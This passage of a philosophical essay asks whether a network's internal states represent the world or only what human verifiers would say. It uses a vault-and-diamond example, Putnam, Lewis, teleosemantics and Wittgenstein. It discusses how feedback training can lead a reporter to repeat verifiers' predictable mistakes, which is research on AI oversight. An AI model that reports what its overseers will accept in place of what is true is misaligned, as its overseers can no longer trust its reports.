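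The experiments also included networks that couldn't do the task, which the theorem doesn't cover. In one experiment, language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has an inner variable for whether the giver is the person named first or second. The researchers trained a non-linear recoding to find this variable, copied its value from one sentence to another, and counted how often the model's answer matched the algorithm's. The score was 100% even for models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, so in these cases the recoding must be doing the task itself.

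In practice the recodings had limits. On the picture task, one algorithm starts by copying the first item, and its score stayed at about 50% with every kind of recoding the researchers used. They suspect that their non-linear recoding was too small to find the variable. The score was also low on the sentence task when they tested it with names they had not used to train the recoding. The theorem guarantees that a suitable recoding exists for all the inputs, but not that anyone can learn it from examples.

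### Whether a restriction is just more theory

Putnam had a general argument against the natural response to rival interpretations, which is to restrict which ones count. Suppose we require "diamond" to refer to whatever causes people to use the word. Putnam replied that this is "just more theory", because the requirement is itself a sentence, and anyone who can reinterpret "diamond" can also reinterpret "cause" to make that sentence true.

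David Lewis answered that a restriction is a condition an interpretation has to meet, not a sentence it has to make true. If the condition is a causal connection, a reading that links "diamond" to cameras fails unless cameras have that connection to the word, and reinterpreting "cause" doesn't create it. Sher adds that a theory of reference has to use words that already have meanings, so we never have to fix the reference of every word at once. The theory can borrow "cause" from other theories, and what we learn about reference may later lead us to revise our understanding of causes.

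A follower of Putnam can still ask what gives our own word "cause" its reference. But people who interpret a network already have a language, and if nothing gives their words determinate meanings, their question about the network has no determinate meaning either. Whether a recoding is linear is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on what the network's states represent. So restrictions can exclude rivals, but for each restriction we need a reason to think that the interpretations it excludes are wrong.

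### Simple and linear maps

Geiger and colleagues give an example of a recoding that looks wrong even though it is simple. Imagine a circuit for the picture task that never compares the second pair separately. One of its variables records whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer directly from all four pictures. The second pair matches exactly when these two variables have the same value:

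| First pair matches | Final answer | Second pair matches (worked out) |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no |
| no | no | yes |
| no | yes | no |

This recoding is one-to-one, so the original algorithm, with its separate *B*₁ and *B*₂, counts as an abstraction of a circuit that has no *B*₂. But the interventions are awkward, because to set *B*₁ to "no match", researchers have to fix one of the circuit's variables and also rewire the other so that it gives "yes" exactly when the second pair differs.

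Geiger and colleagues think this matters little for controlling one fixed behaviour, but does matter for predicting what a system will do in new circumstances. A child who really compares each pair should be able to do the task with arrows as well as with faces. We have less reason to expect this of a circuit whose "comparison" exists only in the recoding. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the best interpretations use vehicles native to the system, and that this could justify preferring linear maps. Each layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can easily use information that lies along a direction.

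Some evidence supports the preference for linear maps. Sutter and colleagues tracked a model with 410 million parameters that began to master the sentence task at around training step 3,000. A large non-linear recoding scored almost perfectly throughout training, but the linear score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to count this in favour of linear maps but couldn't formally justify doing so. The linear score was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even linear maps may do part of the task. Some small networks store information non-linearly, but as of 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

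Linear maps are therefore a reasonable way to look for vehicles, but researchers who agree on a vehicle can still disagree about its content.

### Causal role

Many philosophers hold that a state gets its content from its causal role, meaning its causes and effects. Geiger and colleagues, like Yetman, require a state to carry information that the system uses. Following Harding, they also require that the state can misrepresent. *B*₂ meets all three conditions. It normally indicates whether the second pair matches, and the final answer depends on it. If both faces are smiling and we force *B*₂ to "no match", the network gives a wrong answer.

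The interpretation in this example depends on assuming that the inputs represent pictures and that the output means "yes" or "no". Without these assumptions, the circuit would work just as well for comparing two pairs of coins. Causal role can fix the content of the intermediate states only if something else connects the inputs and outputs to the world. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither the information a state carries nor its use is enough to determine its content. Information works well for perception but less well for concepts such as democracy, and use is often compatible with several contents.

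In the vault example, the state's causal role would have to be quite rich to separate the two readings. If the state only makes the predictor expect a glint on the pedestal, both readings fit. If the predictor also forecasts the checkers' answers, a change in the checkers' eyesight should affect the state if it represents their verdict, but not if it represents the world.

### Natural properties

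In the 1980s Lewis proposed a restriction that does not depend on anything inside the system. Some properties, such as having a certain electric charge, are natural, meaning that they mark real similarities between things, while others, such as being grue, group things that have little in common. Lewis held that this difference is objective, and that when several interpretations fit equally well, the correct one assigns the more natural properties. The permuted reading of our three-object language does badly by this standard, because the only way to say what a predicate's instances have in common across different situations is to describe the permutation.

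Naturalness seems to favour world content. Diamonds share a crystal structure, whereas what the checkers would call a diamond after watching the footage depends on their eyesight and the camera's quality. Naturalness also doesn't depend on whether anyone can verify the content, so if Lewis is right, a state could have a definite truth-condition that nobody could check.

It is unclear why a network's states should represent natural properties. One possible explanation is that natural properties produce recurring regularities, so a network that learns from data will tend to track them. On this explanation, the learning process mostly determines what the states represent. If the data consist of human verdicts, the most useful regularity may therefore be one about the verdicts rather than about a natural property.

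Networks also seem to represent many things that matter to people but not in physics. Chalmers describes a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that found features for Rwanda, sadness and just over half of London's boroughs. Lewis can say that fit outweighs naturalness in such cases, but then we need to know how much weight each has, and nobody has a way to measure that.

### Relational structure

The relations among a network's states may narrow down what those states represent. Francesco Lässig tested this idea in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, using small networks that classify handwritten digits, with one output unit per digit. Lässig shuffled the ten units and tried to identify which digit each one represented from the network's weights alone.

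The method measures how similar each unit's incoming weights are to those of every other unit. Lässig averaged these similarities over five networks with known labels, then tried all 3,628,800 orderings of a new network's units to find the closest match. This identified 38% of the units in networks trained in the standard way, compared with 10% for guessing. It identified all the units in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training. Both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well, so good performance does not guarantee a distinctive structure.

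Lässig then repeated the matching with fewer units. With only two, the method did no better than chance, because the first unit is as similar to the second as the second is to the first, so swapping them leaves the pattern of similarities unchanged. With more units, the pattern became less symmetrical and the method did better relative to chance.

The labels in this experiment came from the five reference networks. If somebody had swapped the labels "3" and "7" in all of them, the method would have recovered the wrong labels just as reliably. Lässig argues that the method discovers structure already in the networks and does not impose a convention. That is true of the match between one network and another, but it doesn't explain what connects either network to digits.

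Resemblances among the digits might determine which unit represents which digit. A handwritten 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0, and if the whole pattern of resemblances has no symmetries, only one assignment of digits to units will fit it. But the pattern wouldn't determine whether a unit represents 3s or what people would call 3s, because the images in the two categories are almost the same, and so are their resemblances to other images.

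### Radical interpretation

In the 1970s Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how someone could interpret a whole person from scratch, a project Davidson called radical interpretation. As Chalmers describes it, Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what he believes, wants and means. Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour. A network is more like Lewis's Karl, since researchers can record everything that happens inside it.

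Davidson and Lewis both relied on a principle of charity to choose between interpretations. Herrmann and Levinstein explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that Davidson's interpreter must assume that most of the subject's beliefs are true. Lewis's interpreter should also ascribe the errors we would have made with the same evidence and training.

The two versions can give different results for the vault. If the vault state is active while the camera replays old footage, only verdict content makes the network right, so an interpreter who maximised true beliefs would choose it. On Lewis's version, world content is also acceptable, because anyone with only the footage would have made the same mistake. If the state is inactive during the replay, charity favours world content.

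Davidson applied charity to a subject's beliefs as a whole, so he wouldn't have chosen an interpretation on the basis of a single run. But a general preference for true beliefs will tend to favour content that is easier to get right. A system trained on people's verdicts may well predict those verdicts more accurately than the facts behind them, and more of its beliefs would then be true if we took them all to be about verdicts.

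### Thought logging

Chalmers proposes thought logging as a modern counterpart of Lewis's project. A thought logger would record an AI system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgment with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. The log has to distinguish between attitudes because believing that a war has started is different from wanting one to start.

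No log of a system's attitudes could be complete, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only active or important attitudes. Existing tools fall well short even of this. Some can list the concepts active in a model, such as "Australia" and "hot", but don't show whether the model has combined them into the thought that Australia is hot. A model's written reasoning consists of whole propositions, but it may be an incomplete or inaccurate account of what led to the answer.

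A logger for the vault would have to choose between "the diamond is in the vault" and "the checkers will say that the diamond is in the vault", which it could do only with a theory of what gives states their content. Chalmers accepts that nobody has a complete theory of this kind, but thinks that partial theories may be enough for some systems and that work on AI could help improve the theories.

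### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein ask what an internal state of a language model must be like to count as a belief. They look inside the model because the usual ways of eliciting beliefs don't work on it. We can find out which of two claims a person thinks more likely by offering them a dollar if the claim they pick turns out to be true, but a language model can't collect the dollar. They propose four standards, which a state can meet to different degrees.

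| Standard | What it requires | Why a record of the checkers' verdicts might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where researchers know the truth and expect the model to know it | The checkers are usually right about such claims too |
| Coherence | It treats negations, combinations and rephrasings of claims consistently | Careful checkers are consistent |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works across subjects | The checkers answer questions on many subjects |
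| Use | The model uses the state, in the way appropriate to a belief, to produce its output | A model trained to please the checkers can use a forecast of what they will say |

Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "true and easily verifiable" and "believed by most Westerners" coincide with truth on any test set that researchers can use, and they think that both could also pass a test of coherence.

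Testing for coherence can help rule out interpretations on which a network's internal state tracks easily verifiable truth or majority opinion. Neither the claim that the Milky Way has an even number of stars nor its negation is easy to verify, so a state that tracked easily verifiable truth would reject both, while a coherent believer must divide their confidence between them. Majority opinion can also be incoherent, since most people may believe *A* and most may believe *B* although only a few believe both.

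Coherence can't exclude a rival interpretation that describes a complete possible world, because exactly one of *A* and not-*A* is true in every possible world. The interpretation "true in the world as the checkers suppose it to be" passes the coherence test to the extent that the checkers' view of the world is consistent and complete. Researchers could expose this rival by testing the state's accuracy on claims that the checkers get wrong, but somebody would have to know the right answers.

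How the system uses a state is a more promising guide to its content. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine altering the state by which a model marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, then checking whether it recommends a newspaper to someone going out in the rain. In the vault, altering a state with world content should affect whatever the system does to protect the diamond, while altering one with verdict content should affect only what depends on people's opinions. But researchers rarely understand a model's overall algorithm well enough to predict these effects. Herrmann and Levinstein note, for example, that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker, though the two behave very differently.

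"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" leaves open whether any state of a language model meets all four of its standards. It includes uniformity partly because uniformity makes a representation useful to researchers. A network that tracked truth by a different method in each subject would score badly on uniformity, but each of its states might still have a definite truth-condition.

### When rival interpretations matter

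Several interpretations will probably meet any reasonable set of standards. Davidson thought this no more worrying than having two temperature scales, since 20°C and 68°F describe the same fact. The comparison fits Putnam's cats-and-cherries example, in which words are given different referents but every sentence keeps its truth-condition. A thought logger that recorded each judgment as a set of possible worlds would make the same entry under both interpretations.

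Two accounts of the algorithm a network uses for a picture task may agree about every input so far but lead us to expect different results when someone retrains it or shows it an unfamiliar kind of picture, such as arrows. Anyone who only wants to predict its answers to familiar pictures can use either account. Some differences in truth-conditions also make little practical difference. For example, if a thief grinds a diamond down to half its size, interpretations may differ over whether the remaining stone still counts as the diamond, but the owner will want to know about the theft either way.

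Anyone who uses the vault state to find out whether the diamond is safe needs to know whether that state has world content or verdict content. We can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit at any temperature, but we can't convert the checkers' verdict into the diamond's location when the camera is replaying old footage.

The standards discussed here depend only on a network's present structure, behaviour and surroundings, so an exact duplicate in the same place would get the same result. But one network might have learned from a camera that recorded the vault, while its duplicate learned from the checkers' reports and happened to end up with the same weights. If a state's content depends partly on its history, the two networks could represent different things, and examining them as they are now would not reveal the difference.

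## Content fixed by causal history and training

According to several theories in the philosophy of mind, the content of a state depends on what causes the state, why the system has it, or how the system uses it. Philosophers developed these theories for animals and people. Each theory has to explain both what a state is about and how it can be false.

### Information and causes

Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, survey theories that explain representation in terms of this relation. On Fred Dretske's definition, a state *s* carries the information that *p* if and only if, in suitable background conditions,

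*P*(*p* | *s*) = 1.

Dretske held that a state represents *p* if it carried the information that *p* at the end of the period in which the subject learned to use it. The state can later occur without *p*, and it is then false. He appealed to learning because if representing *p* were the same as carrying the information that *p*, the state would never occur without *p*, and no representation could be false.

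Dennis Stampe appealed to optimal conditions, in which the mechanisms that produce a representational state are working well. Falling air pressure causes both storms and low barometer readings, so a low reading represents a storm even though neither causes the other. If a cracked barometer gives a low reading on a fine day, we can call that reading false because a working barometer would not have given it.

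Jerry Fodor identified what a state is about by comparing its causes. A painted mule can make someone think "zebra", but it would stop doing so if zebras stopped causing that thought. Zebras would still cause it even if no mule ever fooled anyone. So the thought is about zebras, and anyone who has it on seeing a painted mule is mistaken.

Researchers can easily show that a network's states carry information. Goldstein and Levinstein, for example, report that the probes on the Othello network misread the board only 1.7% of the time. Choosing between world content and verdict content is harder. If nobody tampered with the camera during training, then by the end of training an active vault state made it certain both that the diamond was there and that the checkers would say so. Dretske's account therefore gives the state both contents. Stampe's does too if optimal conditions include a working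 camera.

Fodor's test doesn't depend on what happened in training, but it doesn't clearly show that the state has world content. For the state to have world content, replayed footage must activate it only because diamonds do. But everything the predictor learns about the vault comes through the video, so we could equally say that diamonds activate the state only because they produce footage of that kind, in which case the state would represent the footage. The same problem arises for people, since we see zebras only through patterns of light on the retina. One reply is that many different patterns, as well as sounds and tracks, can produce the thought of a zebra, and zebras are their common cause. The reply would work better for a predictor with several cameras and a scale under the pedestal than for one with a single fixed camera.

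### Functions and the toad

Teleosemantic theories explain a state's content by its function. On the leading view among philosophers of biology, a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait has persisted. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped past animals survive, so only the pumping is a function. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply this view to neurons that fire when there is an edge in the visual scene. Natural selection preserved these neurons because their firing correlated with edges, so their function is to detect edges. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it malfunctions and misrepresents the scene.

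A state can have such a function and still usually be wrong. An animal may react to every rustle as if it were a predator, because a false alarm does far less harm than a missed attack. The state represents predators even if most rustles are only the wind. This is an advantage over accounts that depend on how reliably a state indicates something.

The standard difficulty for teleosemantics concerns toads and frogs, which snap at small, dark things that move past them. A visual state triggers the snap, and natural selection favoured animals with that state because it helped them catch flies. The state could represent a small, dark, moving thing, a fly or food. These readings give different results for some objects:

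| What passes the toad | Small, dark, moving thing | Fly | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fly | true | true | true |
| Digestible beetle | true | false | true |
| Poisoned fly | true | true | false |
| Lead pellet | true | false | false |

If almost everything small, dark and moving in the toad's ancestral pond was an edible fly, a perceptual state that responded to small, dark, moving things also responded to flies and to food. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Karen Neander takes such a state to represent something small, dark and moving. She holds that a perceptual state has the function of being reliably produced by certain features of the surroundings, and the toad's eye responds the same way whether or not the object is edible.

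*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Iwan Williams, 2025) explains Nicholas Shea's view with the example of a frog. Frogs kept the disposition to snap at little black things because those things were flies, or nutritious objects, not because they were little and black. A frog that catches something inedible has therefore failed. This still leaves open whether the frog's representation means "fly" or "nutritious object".

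Neander determines the content of the toad's state from what causes it, and Shea from what made the resulting behaviour successful. A complete record of amphibian evolution would not settle which approach is right. If a state's content depends only on its function, and its function only on evolutionary history, the content of the toad's state is indeterminate. Neander and Shea both avoid this conclusion by adding a principle for choosing among the candidate contents, but that principle then needs a defence.

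Coelho Mollo and Millière set the problem aside in a footnote because they think worries about determinacy are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. This seems right about the toad, because a biologist can explain its feeding without deciding whether it represents "fly" or "food". It is less satisfactory for the vault, where the candidate contents lead to opposite answers in the situation the owner most wants to know about.

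### Training in place of natural selection

Training a neural network resembles natural selection in some ways, although networks don't reproduce. An algorithm measures how bad the network's outputs are (the loss) and changes the weights to reduce it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the weights that survive this process have functions, just as inherited traits do. Mutations are random, while training calculates which small changes would lower the loss, but they don't think this difference matters because both processes provide a standard of normal performance. Animals' learning isn't random either, and many teleosemantic theories already count learning as a source of functions.

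On this view, a network's states can represent something only if the network has the right history. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM", a large language model whose weights were set at random and happen to match those of a trained model exactly. They conclude that its states represent nothing, at least at first, because those states have no causal connection to the world and no process has selected them. An ordinary copy of a trained model differs because its weights result from the original's training.

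This is hard to accept if we think researchers discover representations by opening up a network, because every probe and intervention would give the same results on the Swamp LLM as on the trained model. A teleosemanticist can reply that a lump of tissue that formed by chance might contract exactly like a heart and still not have the function of pumping blood. The Swamp LLM is too unlikely to matter in practice, but real networks with *similar* internals may well have had different training.

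### Structure that a system exploits

On the third account, a state represents somewhat as a map does. A system corresponds structurally to some part of the world if we can assign an internal state *f*(*a*) to each external thing *a* in a way that preserves a pattern of relations. Whenever *a* and *b* stand in a certain relation *S*, the states *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) stand in some relation *R*, which may differ from *S*.

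Williams gives the example of place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell is most active in a particular location, and the cells for neighbouring locations strongly excite each other. Here *S* is the relation of being next to each other, which holds between locations, and *R* is the relation of being strongly connected, which holds between cells. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain finds the shortest way to a goal by running through these connections while the rat stands still. If someone has since blocked a passage, the rat may plan a route that goes through it. The map then misrepresents the maze, and the route fails because the two no longer match.

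Correspondences of this sort are extremely common, as rival interpretations of a network showed. Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence in two ways. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relation *R*. Slight colour differences among the neurons in someone's brain might mirror something outside it, but nothing in the brain responds to them. Second, the system's success must depend on how closely *R* matches *S*. Distances among patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this could not help explain how frogs catch flies.

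Some language models seem to meet the sensitivity requirement. In an experiment Williams describes, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick gave a model a prompt stating that the capital of France is Paris and asking for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the model added a vector to its activations that changed the likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector in other prompts, it changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", but it had no effect in 37% of cases.

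It is harder to say whether this vector corresponds to the relation between countries and their capitals or just to a pattern in how people use the names. Williams supposes that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that hasn't been retrained still answers "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to produce the likeliest next word. So we can't tell which correspondence explains the model's success until we know what counts as success. Williams follows Shea in deciding this by what reinforced the model's behaviour in training. The structural account then depends on history as well, and so also faces the problem of the toad.

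### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything apart from what people take them to mean. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the corresponding question about neural networks the vector grounding problem. A model that learns only from text converts words into vectors and calculates with those vectors, and it is not obvious what connects any of them to coconuts rather than to the word "coconut".

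They distinguish five things that researchers mean by "grounding" and argue that only one, referential grounding, connects a representation to things in the world. A state is grounded in this sense only if it carries information about something in the world and selection or learning gave it the function of carrying that information. Cojocariu agrees in a 2026 reply, *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, that this is the relevant kind of grounding but maintains that the problem is unsolved.

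Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can meet the condition on information indirectly. People write about the world they live in, so facts about the world leave traces in text. Most of us have also never been near enriched uranium and think about it only because of what others have said or written. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise trace a causal chain from cats to writing about cats and then to a model's activations. Williams is more doubtful, because people constantly write about coconuts that are absent, imaginary or long since eaten. (*Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, a 2026 paper by Rhee, describes such reference as derivative and mediated by language, which raises the separate question of whether models inherit content from human words.)

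### Pretraining and feedback

The condition on function causes more disagreement. Most language models go through pretraining and feedback training. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in existing text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the actual token more probable. In one common kind of feedback training, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Further training then makes the first model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

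Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on feedback. If the people comparing answers favour accurate ones, training preserves internal states that help produce true answers, and it preserves them because they carry information about the facts. Those states then have a function that they can fail to perform when the facts are otherwise. Their argument from pretraining is more tentative. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so keeping track of the situation can be a much more efficient way to predict text than memorising sentences. They think this is most plausible in areas with strict rules, such as Othello, where a record of the board helps predict legal moves. In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they are again more confident in the argument from feedback than in the one from pretraining.

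Williams agrees about feedback but judges pretraining by a different measure of success. Pretraining penalises improbable words whether or not they are true, so it reinforces a falsehood when that is the most likely continuation of a sentence. A purely pretrained model therefore has the task of producing probable text, though it may represent the world to do so. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from a country's real capital and then adjust its answer.

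Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic about pretraining. They argue that tracking the world could be an efficient way to predict the next word, just as understanding physics would help predict a physics textbook, and that training would then select for such tracking. They conclude that language models do have robust representations of the world, but leave open whether the models also have beliefs and desires. Their argument relies little on the feedback stage of training. They describe that stage as training models "to tell people what they want to hear" when they set out the obvious reasons for scepticism.

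*Making AI Intelligible*, a 2021 book by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, describes an imaginary system called SmartCredit, which gives a loan applicant named Lucie a score of 550. Developers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases to match the scores that human credit assessors had given. Lucie asks what makes 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness. Cappelen and Dever argue that the answer lies in facts outside the network, including the system's causal history and its role in people's lives. They think studying the network's calculations won't reveal the answer, just as studying a dollar bill's fibres wouldn't reveal why the bill is valuable.

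This approach works best for the final score, which the bank uses in a definite way. Lucie also asks what an output of 13,483 from a neuron in the middle of the network means. The bank first replies that it means nothing by itself, and she is understandably sceptical. The bank does not use that neuron's output directly, so its content, if it has any, must depend more on what the neuron does inside the network and why training gave it that role.

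Part of the dispute about pretraining comes from confusing what training measures with the functions of the states it produces. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, but an organ can have a more specific function. The heart's function is to pump blood, which is how hearts contributed to reproduction. Similarly, training a model to predict text doesn't show that all its states are about text. Nor does it show that any of them are about the world, because a model might predict text well enough from patterns among words.

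Williams proposes an experiment to tell these apart. People often mention Sydney with Australia and Lagos with Nigeria, although neither city is the capital. Researchers could alter a model's activations to match either the real capitals or the most common pairings more closely, and see which change improved its performance more. They should measure performance by how probable the text was for a purely pretrained model, and by how often the answers were true for a model trained on feedback. Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment. When they pushed two models' activations away from a city's correct latitude and longitude, the models became much worse at naming its country. But the researchers measured whether the answers were true, even though both models were purely pretrained, and they tested no rival pattern among the words.

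### Whether content is limited by the verifier

SmartCredit learned from assessors' scores, and nobody told it whether the applicants in those old cases had repaid their loans. It is tempting to conclude that its states can represent only what an assessor would say. We can reconstruct the general argument from the teleosemantic account:

1. A state represents whatever training selected it for tracking.
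2. Feedback rewards only agreement with the verifier's verdict.
3. So a state that results from feedback has verdict content.

On this argument, the network's states would be about the verifier's verdict because the reward depended on that verdict, even if the network could recognise far more than the verifier can. The earlier argument modelled on Dummett was about what a network could learn from people with limited powers of recognition.

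The second premise has a precise version. Let *R* be the event that an answer receives a reward. If the reward depends only on the verdict, then

*P*(*R* | verdict, diamond's location) = *P*(*R* | verdict).

Once we know what the checkers said, the diamond's location gives us no further information about whether the answer was rewarded. If the checkers make predictable mistakes, training favours a reporter that repeats them, as the theorems on feedback showed.

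But the same reasoning applies to every later link in the chain. Between the checkers' verdict and the change in the weights, a computer stores a number. If a software fault stores 0 when the checkers meant 1, the training algorithm uses the 0. Once we know the stored number, the verdict makes no further difference to the weights, so by this reasoning the state should represent the number the computer will store. Similarly, the toad's state should represent the prospect of more descendants, which is the only thing natural selection favors. Almost nobody accepts this about the toad. A defender of the argument therefore needs a reason to stop at the verdict rather than at the diamond or the stored number.

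When the checkers say that the diamond is there, its presence is usually what causes them to say so. If they had tossed a coin instead, tracking the diamond would not have helped the reporter match their answers, and training would not have preserved a state that tracked it. The diamond therefore helps explain why the state persisted. Williams makes a similar point about feedback on language models. When people reject an answer because it is false, its falsehood plays a causal role in shaping the model through their judgment.

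How good this explanation is depends on the checkers. Suppose that SmartCredit's assessors based most of their scores on applicants' finances but marked down everyone from one district regardless. A state that tracks late payments would have persisted largely because late payments make people a worse risk, whereas a state that tracks the district would have persisted only because of the assessors' prejudice, which facts about creditworthiness don't explain. So feedback from the same people can give a network some states that are about the world and others that are about the assessors' verdicts.

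The second premise also leaves out most of the training that networks receive. No rater grades a language model's predictions during pretraining, and the vault's predictor learned from camera recordings rather than grades. Feedback may later change the states that this training produced, or only connect them to the model's answers. If a reporter learns to read one of the predictor's existing states, that state still originated in the predictor's earlier training.

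The first premise is open to doubt. A causal theorist like Fodor rejects it, and the toad example shows that "what the state was selected for tracking" may not pick out just one thing. Even if it does, the argument wrongly assumes that a part has the same job as the whole system. A network that forecasts the checkers' verdicts will usually have to track the diamond as well, so its final answer might represent the verdict while one of the states it relies on represents the diamond. Similarly, the heart's job is to pump blood, even though natural selection acts on an animal's traits through their effect on how many offspring it has.

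Finally, a system may use a state for things that no rater scored. For example, the vault's operating system might use the reporter's state to decide when to lock the doors. If only a state's past fixes its content, a new use doesn't change that content by itself. But Shea also counts a behaviour's contribution to the survival of an individual system as a source of functions. If the owners keep systems that protect their diamonds and scrap those that lose them, a state could persist because it tracks the diamond, even though feedback on answers first produced it. This is still a kind of verification, since the owners must notice the loss at some point, but it doesn't depend on the raters who graded the answers.

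The argument therefore does not establish a general limit on content. Its conclusion is still plausible for states that training shaped through feedback alone, that feed directly into the answer, and that persisted partly because they matched the verifier's mistakes.

### What would favour each reading in the vault

Suppose some of the predictor's training videos show a thief who takes the diamond and makes the camera replay an hour of old footage. The live picture then returns and shows an empty pedestal. During the replay, the checkers would say that the diamond was safe. A predictor that tracked only their verdict would forecast a diamond after the replay too, and its loss would be high. One that tracked the diamond would do better. If the vault state arose this way, training selected it for tracking the diamond in cases where the verdict was wrong. This strongly supports world content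 and doesn't require anyone to label the theft.

Without episodes like this, the predictor's history gives little reason to attribute verdict content to the state, since the verdicts played no part in its training. The more serious alternative to world content is then that the state represents what the camera will show. This resembles Neander's reading of the toad, on which the toad's state represents something close to what affects its eye.

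For a reporter that learned entirely from the checkers' grades, what matters most is whether they made mistakes:

| Feedback in training | Content it favours |
|---|---|
| The checkers made predictable mistakes, and the state changed to match them | Verdict content |
| The checkers made mistakes, but the state followed the diamond and a later stage adjusted the answer | World content for the state, verdict content for the answer |
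| Many groups of checkers with different weaknesses, all usually right because of what happened | World content |
| One group of checkers, always right | Neither |

In the third row, the diamond explains the rewards better than any one group's opinions do, because it is the main thing the groups' verdicts have in common. In the last row, as in the toad's case, the diamond and the verdict always occurred together, so the history of rewards does not favour one over the other. Other parts of the network might still determine which one the reporter represents, for example if the reporter reused a state that the predictor had already developed for tracking diamonds.

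Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, in which a language model gives instructions to a robot but is not trained further on the robot's successes and failures. They conclude that the robot's body adds nothing to what the language model's states represent. By the same reasoning, a second camera added to the vault after training would not change the content of the predictor's states until further training used it.

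The state might also have neither of these contents. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that networks may use categories that are partly or entirely alien to us, because their training is so unlike human life. The vault state might track something like "bright object that stays put unless a person comes near", which covers the diamond and many fakes. Cappelen and Dever caution against inferring alien contents too quickly from obscure calculations, because human brains are also obscure and we still ascribe familiar thoughts to people. Their caution is fair, but it doesn't rule out alien contents in a network with such a narrow range of experience.

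If the state has the function of tracking the diamond, its truth-condition can extend beyond what the checkers could verify. A neuron with the function of detecting edges can correctly represent an edge that no one else will ever see, because selection requires only that edges made a difference on some past occasions. Likewise, the vault state could be true at midnight even if the building burns down a minute later.

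But those past occasions are finite, so Kripke's sceptical problem arises again. The same training fits both the function of tracking diamonds and the function of tracking diamonds except in vaults that are about to burn down. A teleosemanticist can answer that being a diamond explains the state's past success, and that adding the exception explains nothing further. This answer is reasonable if some explanations are objectively better than others. Anyone who thinks the choice between explanations depends on how we classify things will look for the standard of correctness in our practices.

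## Whether determinate content requires a shared practice

If no explanation is objectively better than another, a state's history cannot determine whether it means "diamond" or "diamond, except in vaults that are about to burn down". Several philosophers have looked for the missing standard in how people use words together and correct one another. Some conclude that nothing could count as a mistake for a thinker who had always been alone. This would count against a network's internal states having determinate content, because nobody uses them to talk to anybody else.

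### A diary that only one person can read

In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein asks whether there could be a language whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains that only the speaker could ever understand such a language, whereas somebody could in principle decipher any secret code.

Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary in which he writes "S" whenever he has a certain sensation. He can't define "S" in words that others would understand, so he can only concentrate on the sensation as he writes it. Some days later he writes "S" again, and the question is what it means this time.

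He might say it means the kind of sensation he is having now. But then the sensation that is supposed to make the entry true also supplies its meaning, so no entry could be false. Or he might say it means the sensation he named before. This helps only if the first entry established a way of using the sign, which later entries could match or fail to match. His only reason to think it did is that he seems to remember it. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports are true. He concludes that "whatever is going to seem correct to me is correct", and so we can't talk about "correct" here.

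According to the encyclopedia, Wittgenstein doubts whether the diarist ever defined anything. A fallible memory can still be a memory of something, but it can't create what it is supposed to be a memory of. The diarist's problem is therefore indeterminacy, not underdetermination. The argument would be weak if it were about unreliable memory, as many readers have taken it to be, because people misremember the meanings of public words too. *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* reduces the reasoning to two premises: any language needs a difference between being right and seeming right, and a private language can't provide one.

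Wittgenstein then supposes that whenever the diarist writes "S", a manometer shows that his blood pressure is rising. Now the sign has a use, and an entry can be wrong. But "S" could simply mean that his blood pressure is rising, and it no longer matters whether the sensation was really the same each time. The manometer helps because its reading does not depend on the diarist's impression, and no second person has to be involved.

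### Agreement with a community

Kripke found a stronger requirement in the same book. Wittgenstein, as Kripke reads him, concedes the sceptic's main point, that no fact about Jones makes it the case that he means addition rather than quus by "+". He then asks when people may say "Jones means addition" and what use saying it is to them, rather than what would make it true.

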